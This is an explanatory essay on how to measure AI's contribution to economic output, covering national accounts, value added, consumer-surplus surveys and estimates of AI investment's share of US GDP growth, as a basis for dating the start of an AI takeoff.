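# Measuring what AI adds to economic output, and using it to date a takeoff

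## Output, productivity and takeoff: the terms needed

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with a significant effect on the world to AI with a transformative one, meaning a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It might last a month or many decades. Measuring its length requires a starting event. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which studies how quickly AI could come to automate cognitive work, suggests starting when AI is adding about $5 trillion a year to world output.

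Dating a takeoff is useful for practical reasons. Davidson's main concern is the time left to respond. A faster takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence that AI is dangerous and the point of no return, and less time for researchers to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do comparable harm. Dated milestones also make forecasts easier to check. Early milestones that arrive on schedule give some reason to trust the forecaster's later ones, and a missed milestone still leaves time to revise the forecast.

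To check a claim that AI passed the $5 trillion mark last year, one needs to know the size of world output and how much of it exists because of AI. World output is easier to establish, because national statistical offices measure their own economies and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adds up the results. No comparable official figure exists for AI. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) finds that official classifications are too coarse to isolate AI, and notes that statistical agencies do not yet systematically collect data on the AI services that firms buy. Britain's Office for National Statistics has started asking firms whether they use AI, but the survey runs only every three years and does not record what they spent.

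### Two sums, one total

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a period, usually a quarter or a year. The equivalent for the whole world is gross world product. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up each producer's value added, which is the value of what it sells minus the cost of the inputs it buys from others. They can also add up spending on final products, which consists of household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports.

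In a hypothetical country with three firms, a power company sells $20 of electricity to an AI company, which sells $60 of AI services to a software firm. The software firm uses those services and $10 of imported data to make software that it sells for $200.

| Firm | Sales | Inputs bought from others | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| AI company | $60 | $20 | $40 |
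| Software firm | $200 | $70 | $130 |
| Total | $280 | $90 | **$190** |

GDP can also be measured by what buyers spend. Households spend $110 on the software. The power company and the AI company together spend $50 on software they will use for years, which makes it investment. The government buys $25 worth, and customers abroad buy $15 worth. The total is $200, and subtracting the $10 that pays for the foreign data again gives a GDP of $190.

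The spending sum leaves out the electricity and the AI services because they are intermediate goods, which firms buy and use up in making something else. The price of the software already covers their cost. Adding up all sales would give $280, but that total counts the electricity three times (in its own sale, in the price of the AI services and in the price of the software). Economists call this total gross output, and it can move quite differently from GDP. Financial Express reported in *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) that real gross output in the United States rose at an annual rate of 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for real GDP, which means that purchases of inputs were growing faster than value added.

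Because of netting out, the accounts of AI companies don't show how much AI adds to economic output. Suppose the AI company in the example raises its price from $60 to $80 and the software firm absorbs the increase. The AI company's value added rises by $20, the software firm's falls by $20, and GDP is still $190. The AI company's revenue has grown by a third, but the economy has produced nothing more. If the software firm instead uses AI to make and sell more software with the same staff, GDP does rise, but much or all of the gain may appear in the software firm's row of the table. Coyle and Poquiz draw a parallel with the age of steam. Tables of what industries buy from each other, if they had existed then, would have recorded growing volumes of steam engines and cotton, but not the factory system.

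How a firm's spending on AI enters GDP depends on whether it counts as an investment or an intermediate good. Business investment covers structures, durable equipment, computer software and changes in inventories, according to a guide to the GDP figures from the exchange operator CME Group (2024). A firm that buys a server is therefore investing, and the purchase enters GDP as final spending. If the firm instead pays a monthly fee for AI that runs on someone else's server, it is buying an intermediate good, and the fee nets out. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, lists AI as a distinct type of software, which should help measure the AI that firms own but does much less for the AI services they rent.

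Imports cause more confusion than any other item in the spending sum. Statisticians subtract them only because they are already included in other items, such as consumption and investment, so buying from abroad does not in itself shrink the economy. *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years* (NDTV Profit, 2025) explains that goods made outside the country are deducted "but counted when consumed". The same applies to equipment. If a company imports $1 billion of servers, investment and imports each rise by $1 billion, and GDP does not change.

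Tables of percentage-point contributions split a growth rate among its components. *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a summary by Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (JEC), divides third-quarter growth of 3.4% into consumer spending (2.5 points), business fixed investment (1.8), inventories (1.6), government (0.9), housing (−0.1) and net exports (−3.3). Some of the consumption and investment consisted of imported goods, which the trade line subtracts, so the table does not show that the economy would have grown by 6.7% without foreign trade.

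### Prices and quantities

US GDP was $33.0 trillion in that quarter, at an annual rate. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, both at market exchange rates. Five trillion dollars is therefore about 4% of world output, or about 15% of US output. The IMF also publishes a total at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels between countries. By that measure, world output in 2025 was $210.3 trillion, and $5 trillion was only 2.4% of it. A dollar threshold for world output should therefore specify whether it uses market exchange rates or purchasing power parity.

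The proposed threshold must also be stated in a particular year's prices. Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it rises when prices rise even if nobody produces anything more. Real GDP removes the price changes and tracks quantities. The IMF projects that nominal world output will grow by $8.1 trillion between 2025 and 2026, well over the threshold, but real growth of 2.6% accounts for only about $3.1 trillion of that. Changes in prices and exchange rates account for the rest.

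To turn nominal output into real output, statisticians divide it by a deflator, a price index for the goods and services concerned. If a country's output goes from $100 to $106 while the deflator rises by 4%, real output has gone from 100 to 106/1.04, or about 101.9. For small changes it is enough to subtract one growth rate from the other. The American figures for 2026 show how much this can matter:

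| Annualised growth | Second quarter | Third quarter (advance estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| Deflator | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Real GDP | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Nominal growth slowed sharply while real growth picked up. This comparison depends on price data, which are weak for AI. If a service improves at an unchanged price and the deflator misses the improvement, measured real output will be too low. Coyle and Poquiz stress this risk.

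The first published GDP figures are soon revised. On 25 November 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, raised its estimate of third-quarter real growth from 3.4% to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). These are annualised rates, which show what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a full year, so the revision raised the estimated level of output in the quarter by only about 0.2%.

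### Levels and growth rates

GDP is a flow, so AI's contribution to it is given per year, as in "$5 trillion a year". The phrase most naturally means that each year's output is $5 trillion higher than it would have been without AI. Readers can easily mistake this claim about the level of output for the much stronger claim that AI makes output grow by an extra $5 trillion every year.

A one-time rise in output and a permanent rise in its growth rate can look alike for a while. In an economy with an output of 100 that grows by 2% a year, AI could lift output by 4% in the first year, on top of normal growth, after which growth returns to 2%. Or it could raise the growth rate to 3% permanently. After four years output would be about 112.6 in both cases. After twenty years it would be 154.5 in the first case and 180.6 in the second, compared with 148.6 without AI.

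Since $5 trillion is about 4% of world output, a one-time rise of that size from AI would be enough to cross the threshold. Spread over five years, it would add less than one percentage point to annual growth, and after that it would have no effect on the growth rate. Davidson defines the end of takeoff by the growth rate, with AI counting as transformative when, for example, it has made the economy grow about ten times as fast. Because his suggested start depends on the level of output instead, an economy could reach it without being on any path to the end.

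### Productivity and what remains unexplained

Output can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more in each hour. Labour productivity, real output per hour worked, isolates the latter. It does not reveal why an hour yields more. The workers may have better or more plentiful equipment, or they may have found a better way to use what they already had. Economists separate these with growth accounting:

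growth of output = (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

or, in symbols,

g(Y) = α·g(K) + (1 − α)·g(L) + g(A)

Here Y is real output, K the stock of machines, buildings, software and other capital, L hours worked, and α the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), written A, is the part of output growth that the measured inputs do not account for. Using income shares as weights assumes that firms pay for each input roughly what a little more of it would add to output. That assumption is shaky where firms have a lot of market power.

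Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 0.5%, and capital's share of income is 0.4. Capital then accounts for 1.6 points of the growth and labour for 0.3, which leaves 1.1 points for TFP. Labour productivity grows by about 2.5% (3 minus 0.5). Of that, 1.4 points come from each worker having more capital, since capital grows 3.5 points faster than hours and 0.4 × 3.5 is 1.4. The remaining 1.1 points come from TFP.

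Data centres are capital, so a boom in building them for AI can raise labour productivity without any growth in TFP. But if a language model drafts letters for an insurance company's staff, and this lets them handle more claims in the same hours on the same computers, most of the gain counts as TFP growth, provided the statistics record the extra claims as output.

Coyle and Poquiz accept that AI's effect could be inferred from TFP or from software investment, but they would rather have agencies record AI services directly, partly because this would improve attribution. The case for direct recording is strong because TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it includes every error in the other terms, along with changes in management or in how hard firms run their machines. Even the output term is uncertain. Gross domestic income should equal GDP, since every dollar of value added is also somebody's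 income, yet the BEA estimated that in the second quarter of 2026 real gross domestic income grew at 2.6% and real GDP at 2.2%. Using the income figure would have raised estimated annualised TFP growth by 0.4 points, even though the technology in use was the same.

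## Four meanings of the value AI adds

People who say how much AI adds to the economy may mean any of four quantities. AI companies' revenue is what their customers pay them. The AI sector's value added is that revenue minus the cost of inputs bought from other companies, such as electricity and rented computing power. AI's counterfactual contribution is actual output minus what output would have been without AI. The surplus to users is the most they would be willing to pay for AI minus what they do pay, and it can be large even for someone who pays nothing.

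Anyone with full access to the companies' accounts could work out their revenue and value added. The counterfactual contribution and the surplus are harder to measure, because the first depends on what the economy would have produced without AI and the second on the most that users would have paid for it. Davidson's $5 trillion a year is a counterfactual contribution. The figures in the news are mostly revenue, since that is what companies publish.

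### One accounting firm

Suppose an accounting firm with a $6 million payroll starts paying an AI company $200,000 a year for a system that cuts the hours needed for the firm's existing work by 20%. That $200,000 is the AI company's revenue from the firm. If the AI company spends $80,000 of it on computing power and other purchases, its value added is $120,000. The other $80,000 is value added by its suppliers, assuming they are all in the same country.

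The hours that the AI frees cost the firm $1.2 million in wages. If the staff spend them on extra work for clients, as productively as before, output rises by about $1.2 million. (If they also use the AI on the extra work, so that all of it takes 80% of the hours it used to, they can do 25% more work, worth $1.5 million on the same valuation.) The firm's value added rises by only $1.0 million, because it pays $0.2 million for the AI, which counts as value added by the AI company and its suppliers. If the engineers and chips behind the system would otherwise have produced $0.2 million of something else, the economy as a whole is only $1.0 million better off.

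If the staff instead spend the freed hours waiting for work, output does not rise. The firm's value added falls by $0.2 million, and that of the AI company and its suppliers rises by the same amount. Clients receive nothing more, though the staff have easier days, which they may value highly.

| | Freed hours used as productively as before | Freed hours idle |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's revenue | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
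| AI company's value added | $0.12 million | $0.12 million |
| Counterfactual contribution to output | up to $1.2 million | nothing |
| Surplus to the firm | up to $1.0 million | −$0.2 million |

The firm might also dismiss a fifth of its staff. If they find equally productive jobs elsewhere, output still rises by $1.2 million, but the increase appears in their new employers' accounts. If they stay unemployed, there is no increase. So the same system at the same price can add $1.2 million to output or nothing, depending on the labour market.

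Whether the firm keeps its gain depends on its competitors. Suppose it cuts its payroll, so that its total costs, including the AI, fall by $1.0 million. While its rivals still work the old way, it can charge the old fees and keep the $1.0 million as profit. Once they buy the same system, competition may lower fees until clients get the whole $1.0 million. The AI company still receives $0.2 million. Spending on accounting has then dropped by $1.0 million, and unless the deflator reflects the lower fees, the statistics will show a fall in real output that didn't happen.

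Competition also makes it easy to count the surplus twice. The firm no longer earns extra profit from the AI, but it would still want about $1.0 million to give it up, because without it the firm would have to match its rivals' fees at its old costs. The clients' gain already includes that sum.

### Reading company accounts

Revenue figures need care even before anyone subtracts inputs from them. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion by applying the methods they used for its competitor Anthropic. The actual figure in September was about $50 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI calculates this figure by combining revenue from active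 subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage.

An AI company's value added depends on accounting rules as well as on its revenue and spending. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If Anthropic bought all of that from other companies and used it up within the period, subtracting it leaves value added of $7.3 billion. But Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), which also proposes a separate "AI GDP" for the sector, treats training as investment in a lasting asset, much as national accounts already treat research and development. If all $5.9 billion counts as investment that Anthropic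 makes for itself, that amount goes back into the company's output, and value added rises to about $13.3 billion. Both totals leave out purchases such as marketing, and the larger one also leaves out the researchers' wages, which would count towards the value of the new models.

Value added also differs from profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Value added includes staff wages, while profit is what remains after paying them, so a company can lose money and still have positive value added.

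### Where the definitions disagree

Free chatbots are the best-known difficulty. In the autumn of 2026 ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, the latest share available, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI gave matching totals in December, with 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The count of payers includes seats that businesses pay for, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In February the company had reported over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million business subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly 6.6%. The share is rising, but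 more than nine in ten users still pay nothing.

Free users bring an AI company costs but no sales, apart from advertising, which was earning OpenAI $3 billion at an annual rate by late 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of the year. The computing power a company buys to serve free users lowers its value added, however much they like the service. GDP also has no household purchase to record. Coyle and Poquiz list three proposed remedies: counting the cost of providing the service as household consumption, asking people in choice experiments what it is worth to them, and valuing it at the price of the paid version. For a user who costs $2 a month to serve, would want $12 a month to give it up, and has turned down a $20 subscription, the remedies give values of $2, $12 and $20. The $20 is surely too high, since the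 user has declined to pay it.

A business can also profit from AI by taking customers from its competitors. A furniture shop that uses AI to target its advertising may win $1 million of sales from the shop across town. It has good reason to keep paying for the AI, but people are buying about as much furniture as before. If the rival then buys the same AI to win its customers back, AI revenue doubles while total furniture sales stay about the same. Output rises only to the extent that the AI brings other gains, such as better advertising that lowers the cost of selling.

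Revenue also overstates AI's contribution when AI replaces older software, because part of that revenue pays for work the older software already did. Suppose a company cancels a $150,000 translation program and buys an AI system for $200,000 that does the same job with results worth $60,000 more. The AI company's revenue is $200,000, but output is only $60,000 higher than if the customer had kept the old program, and the customer is $10,000 better off. Such cases will be common because software companies are building language models into products that people already pay for, such as Microsoft Office and Adobe Acrobat. The bill for an office-software subscription doesn't show how much of the price is for AI.

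AI used at home can lower GDP while making people better off. For example, a woman who used to pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return might do it herself with a free chatbot. Household spending on accounting then falls by $300, and GDP falls with it unless she spends the money on something else or the accountant finds other work. As Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* notes, GDP leaves out unpaid work at home, so her own labour doesn't offset the loss, and her gain is counted only in the surplus.

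Surplus does worst at measuring harmful uses. Suppose a fraudster pays $1,000 for AI to write convincing messages and uses them to steal $50,000. The AI company's revenue and value added rise just as they would with an honest customer. The theft itself moves money without producing anything, but output may fall if the victims spend working time trying to recover the money, or rise if they pay for repairs and better security. The fraudster's surplus is up to $49,000. Adding up only users' surplus would count this as a benefit of AI, so the calculation also has to subtract everyone else's losses.

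### The world without AI

The counterfactual contribution handles most of these cases better than revenue does, but it requires a description of the economy without AI. Economic historians faced the same difficulty with the railways. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economist Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without them. He estimated how much more it would have cost to move the goods that the railways carried between the same places by river, canal and wagon. He called this extra cost the "social saving" of the railways.

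Shipping by water was often cheaper per ton than shipping by rail, so Fogel had to add costs that freight rates leave out: greater cargo losses on boats, transfers between boats and wagons, and the bigger stocks merchants would have needed because canals were slow and froze in winter. With these included, the social saving on farm products shipped between regions was about 0.6% of national product, and his estimate for all freight was under 5%. On Fogel's figures, the country would have reached the same income a year or two later without railways, which many historians had thought indispensable to American growth.

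Fogel thought his method overstated the loss from not having railways. Without them, farmers would have moved closer to the water or shipped less, which would have been cheaper than sending all the same goods between the same places by other means. Paul David and other critics thought the method left out too much. Railways let a factory sell to the whole country, so it could grow large enough to use methods that would not have been profitable if it sold to only one town. If railways made manufacturing more productive in this way, the loss without them would have been larger than the extra cost of freight.

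The $1.2 million in the accounting example is a social saving, meaning the cost of doing the same work in the old way. It has both of the faults that people found in Fogel's estimate. It may be too high, because without AI the firm might have dropped its least useful tasks rather than pay $1.2 million to keep doing them. It also leaves out work that nobody would have bought at the old price, such as a full monthly audit for a corner shop. This omission probably grows as the technology becomes more capable. The social saving works fairly well for an AI that only speeds up existing tasks, but not for one that discovers new materials.

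A claim about AI's contribution therefore has to say which AI is missing, from when, and where. Removing all machine learning would take away most web search and banks' fraud detection, while removing only language models would take away much less. Losing language models tomorrow would do more damage than never having had them, because people have reorganised their work around them and would need time to change it back. If one company lost access while its competitors kept theirs, it would mostly lose customers to them, as in the furniture example, so the claim has to assume the AI is missing everywhere at once.

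For a threshold in world output, it makes sense to hold fixed population, natural resources, government policy and technology that does not depend on AI. Investment, jobs and prices must be free to adjust, because the money that went into data centres would have gone into other things, some of them productive, and companies would have hired more people or improved their older software. Assuming that nothing would replace the data centres would repeat, on a larger scale, the assumption that farmers keep sending the same wheat along the same routes. The scenario without AI must also exclude inventions that people made with AI, or the estimate will miss the sort of gain David had in mind.

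Even with all this settled, contributions of this kind can sum to more than total output. Modern AI cannot run without electricity, for example, so any output that needs both counts in full towards the contribution of each. If AI contributes 4% of world output, everything else therefore contributes more than the remaining 96%.

### Asking people what they would accept

Researchers can measure surplus without describing a whole economy, because each person only has to imagine their own life without the product. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and other economists use surplus in GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which they propose as a companion to GDP. They ask people whether they would give up a product for a stated sum. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explored the method on digital goods, many of which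 have no price.

A person's willingness to accept is the least money they would take to go without a product. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would pay up to $50 should want about $30 a month to give it up, because they would also save the $20 fee. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore treats willingness to accept as equal to consumer surplus at the market price.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put the question to American users of generative AI in July 2025 and March 2026. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Each respondent saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return. A single yes or no says little about one person's valuation,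 but the share who refuse at each price traces out a demand curve. The economists fitted it with a logit model, in which the probability that a person accepts an offer of p dollars is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β·ln p))

α and β come from the answers. The median valuation is e^(−α/β), the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area from $0 to $500 under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer, because each extra dollar adds that share to the mean. The annual surplus is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months.

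| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents after data cleaning | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the median for 2025 is $2.27.) After a further survey of 2,000 people in July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the total at $183 billion. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the increase in the total came from new users.

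The mean valuation is far above the median. In March 2026 half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11, and a minority with very high valuations supplied most of the total. An earlier estimate, for 2024, shows how much the result can depend on that minority. Collis multiplied 82.3 million users by $98 a month to get $97 billion a year. The share of users who refused his offers was 55.9% at $1, 42.1% at $20, 27.5% at $150 and 12.2% at $400. Joining all seven of his points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of almost exactly $98, and half of that area lies between $150 and $400, where he made no offers. If refusals fell sharply just above $150, the surplus would be much smaller.

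At the top of the range, the calculation probably understates the value instead. In 2026, 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation treats $500 as their limit. Each $100 added to the $500 ceiling could raise the monthly mean by up to $12, or the annual total by about $17 billion.

On the published figures, the surplus grew almost 50% between July 2025 and March 2026, but this growth rate is less certain than the estimate for either date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the number of users from a separate series on adoption. For the July 2025 survey they used the series' value for early 2025, 48% of adults, but it had risen to 52% by May and was 55% in August. Using 55% raises the 2025 surplus to about $133 billion and lowers the growth to just under 30%. The true growth may be somewhat higher than that, because the March 2026 figure also uses an older adoption rate, from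 November 2025.

People may also not mean what they say in the AI surveys. Brynjolfsson (2025) describes GDP-B experiments on other goods in which participants could actually lose the product, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The AI surveys have no such check, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical answers may be biased. They expect the bias to be similar in each survey, which would make changes over time more informative than levels. That is reasonable, but the problem with the adoption rates affects those changes.

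The answers do at least vary as one would expect if people were thinking about their own use. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor. The median valuation was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users, and using AI for work added $9.10. A paid subscription added only $2.90, perhaps because subscribers who gave up the tools would also save the fee.

Vendors seem to have captured a small part of this value, at least at first. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson compare the $97 billion for 2024 with about $7 billion of US revenue. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue, which is based on a forecast from that July. They compare the vendors' small share with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 3% of the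 social returns from major technologies in the late twentieth century. Total revenue has since grown much faster than the surplus estimates, so the ratios for 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to the present. This growth does not refute the comparison, because most of it may well come from businesses, which the surveys do not cover.

### Surplus is not output

The $183 billion surplus from AI isn't comparable to US GDP, because GDP values everything at its price and leaves out the surplus. People would pay enormous sums for drinking water if they had to, for example, but GDP includes only their water bills. Dividing the $183 billion by GDP gives more than half a percent, but this overstates AI's relative size because it compares the surplus from AI with the price of all other goods. A fair comparison would need the surplus on every product in the economy, and that total would be far larger than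 GDP.

Some of the surplus may also be in GDP already. Almost half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI for their jobs. When they say how much they would need to be paid to go without it, they are presumably thinking in part of the work they could no longer get done, which their employers' output already includes. Adding the survey figure to an estimate of AI's effect on productivity, such as the task-based projections, would count that work twice.

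Supporters of GDP-B have a partial answer based on price indexes. Economists can treat a product that doesn't exist yet as having a price so high that nobody buys it, called its reservation price. The product's arrival is then a large fall in price, and a deflator that omits this fall will understate the growth of real output. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman's finding that the US price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it was slow to include mobile phones. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use reservation prices to derive a lower bound on what a new good adds to real GDP growth, and they extend the theory to free goods. Part of the value of a free chatbot therefore belongs in real output in principle, but measuring it requires knowing the reservation price, which for AI means relying on the top of the demand curve, where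 the survey evidence is thinnest.

The distinction between surplus and output also matters for dating a takeoff, because companies and governments can invest extra output in more chips, power stations and research. Such investment is one way AI could speed up its own development. The pleasure or convenience people get from a free chatbot is just as real to them, but it can't be invested in this way.

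## AI investment in the growth figures

Building AI is a large economic activity, and it counts towards GDP before anyone uses the result. In 2025 technology companies were spending so much on data centres that economists tried to work out how much of American growth came from this spending. Starting from the same official accounts, Jason Furman of Harvard University got 92%, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis got 39%, and Goldman Sachs got "basically zero".

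### Three answers for 2025

A component's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate, so a small component can contribute a lot if it grows fast enough. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Furman's calculation for the first half of 2025. Investment in information processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP, but it accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman calculated that without it, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. Official figures at the time showed average growth of 1.6% over the two quarters, so he was attributing about 1.5 percentage points to these categories.

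The 92% figure looks high even before any adjustment for imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that investment in the same categories grew at annual rates of 36% and 20% in the two quarters. At the average rate of 28%, spending that makes up 4% of the economy contributes about 1.1 points, or 70% of growth. The paper also cites estimates of 1.1 points from JPMorgan and 70% from the investment bank Evercore ISI. According to Fortune (2025), Pantheon Macroeconomics put AI's contribution at a much lower 0.5 points in August 2025, when official growth for the half-year still stood at 1.1%.

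The 39% comes from *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), which covers the first nine months of 2025 and counts research and development and data centres as well as hardware and software. A briefing by Peer Labs (2026) gives the paper's total as 0.97 percentage points, without subtracting imports. That is 39% of the official growth rate, which averaged 2.5% over the three quarters. The paper's share is less than half of Furman's, even though it counts more kinds of spending. This is largely because GDP grew at 4.3% in the third quarter, while growth in information processing equipment and software slowed to 5%.

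Rubinton thinks 39% is probably the maximum, because her categories include spending unrelated to AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. She also thinks the idea of an AI-dependent economy took hold in early 2025 because companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs, which distorted the growth figures and made AI look more important than it was.

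Goldman's estimate of "basically zero" covers all of 2025, when the economy grew by 2.2%, and depends on subtracting imported equipment. The Spokesman-Review doesn't list the categories Goldman counted. Other analysts who subtract imports get small positive numbers. Joseph Politano, who writes the newsletter Apricitas Economics, puts the contribution at about 0.2 percentage points, or 9% of the year's growth.

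| | Furman | St. Louis Fed | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of growth | 92% | 39% | "basically zero" |
| Period | January to June 2025 | January to September 2025 | all of 2025 |
| Spending counted | information processing equipment, software | hardware, software, research and development, data centres | AI investment |
| Imports | not subtracted | not subtracted | subtracted |
| Growth in the period | about 1.6% | about 2.5% | 2.2% |

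Shares of growth are a poor way to express AI investment's contribution, because they depend so heavily on the denominator. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that official growth figures for 2025 have been revised since Furman wrote, from −0.6% to 0.1% in the first quarter and from 3.8% to 4.0% in the second. With the investment figures unchanged, his 1.5 points would now be just under three-quarters of growth. Some analysts also use a different denominator. S&P Global attributed 80% of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centres and other high-tech spending, but that measure leaves out trade, inventories and government.

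The shares of growth attributed to individual components can add up to more than 100%. Household consumption contributed 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points in the first two quarters of 2025, about two-thirds of growth according to the figures available at the time. Adding Furman's 92% brings the total to nearly 160%, which negative contributions from other components reduce to 100%.

### The import subtraction

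Computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, according to technology analysts cited by The Spokesman-Review. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 and imports all $75 of the equipment:

| | Effect on US GDP |
|---|---|
| Investment | +$100 |
| Imports | −$75 |
| Total | **+$25** |

The $25 is what people in the United States produced, such as the building and the wiring. Subtracting the $75 only cancels spending already counted in investment, as with any import. If the company had put up the building and left it empty, investment would have risen by $25 and imports would not have changed, so GDP would still have risen by $25.

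Chip imports reduce GDP only if they replace chips that American factories would otherwise have made, and there are few American substitutes for this equipment. News reports still often treat the subtraction of imports in the GDP formula as a loss. In November 2026, WSB Radio's *GDP report to provide revision of 3rd quarter data* said that AI "likely pushed down" third-quarter GDP because technology firms had imported so many semiconductors.

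The example simplifies where a server's value comes from. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them. If $30 of the $75 pays for American design, the accounts should record $30 of exported services, and GDP should rise by $55 instead of $25. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the official statistics may miss some of this income, in which case subtracting the full price of imported hardware makes AI's contribution look too small.

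In an accounting exercise covering the first three quarters of 2025, three economists at the Bank of Italy subtract imports of computers, peripherals and parts from the growth contribution of information processing equipment and software. Those imports were worth more than half of all investment in information processing equipment. Subtracting them lowers the first-quarter contribution from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3, and leaves 0.6 and 0.2 in the next two quarters. The economists put the average at around 20% of GDP growth, although their rounded figures imply closer to 15%.

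Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that technology investment had not overtaken American consumer spending as the main source of growth, since consumption contributed up to 2.4 percentage points in a quarter. Their comparison slightly favors consumption, because they subtract imports from technology investment but not from consumption. Rubinton gives the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which raises consumption by $1,000 but GDP by only about $500. Politano says that analysts rarely subtract imports when calculating a single sector's contribution, but he does so for AI because so much of its equipment comes from abroad.

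It is also unclear which imports to subtract. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found that computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. An estimate that counts the whole cost of data centres but subtracts only imported computers will therefore be too high. But some imported computers end up on office desks and in homes, and subtracting those makes the estimate too low.

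This problem doesn't arise for world output, because the $75 that US statisticians subtract counts as output in the countries that made the equipment, such as Taiwan or Mexico. The $100 data centre therefore adds $100 to gross world product, assuming that the workers and factories would otherwise have been idle. Goldman's estimate of zero would be a bad guide to a threshold like Davidson's, which concerns the whole world, though it may be a good estimate for American growth.

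### The figures for 2026

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board have produced a similar estimate that runs into 2026. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and then subtract net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. They calculate each contribution with a formula that is approximately

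contribution = (N / GDP) × 4 × (quarterly growth of the category, in per cent)

where N / GDP is the category's share of nominal GDP in the previous quarter and the 4 converts a quarterly rate into an annual one. (The full version has a further term to allow for compounding.) A category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter contributes 0.04 × 4 × 5, or 0.8 points.

The trade figures don't separate the computers that companies buy from those that households buy. Soto and colleagues therefore multiply computer imports by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods (excluding cars and food), and do the same for exports. If capital goods were 60% of that import total, they would subtract 60% of computer imports. This assumes that computers divide between companies and households in the same proportion as other goods, which is crude but better than treating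 every imported computer as a company purchase.

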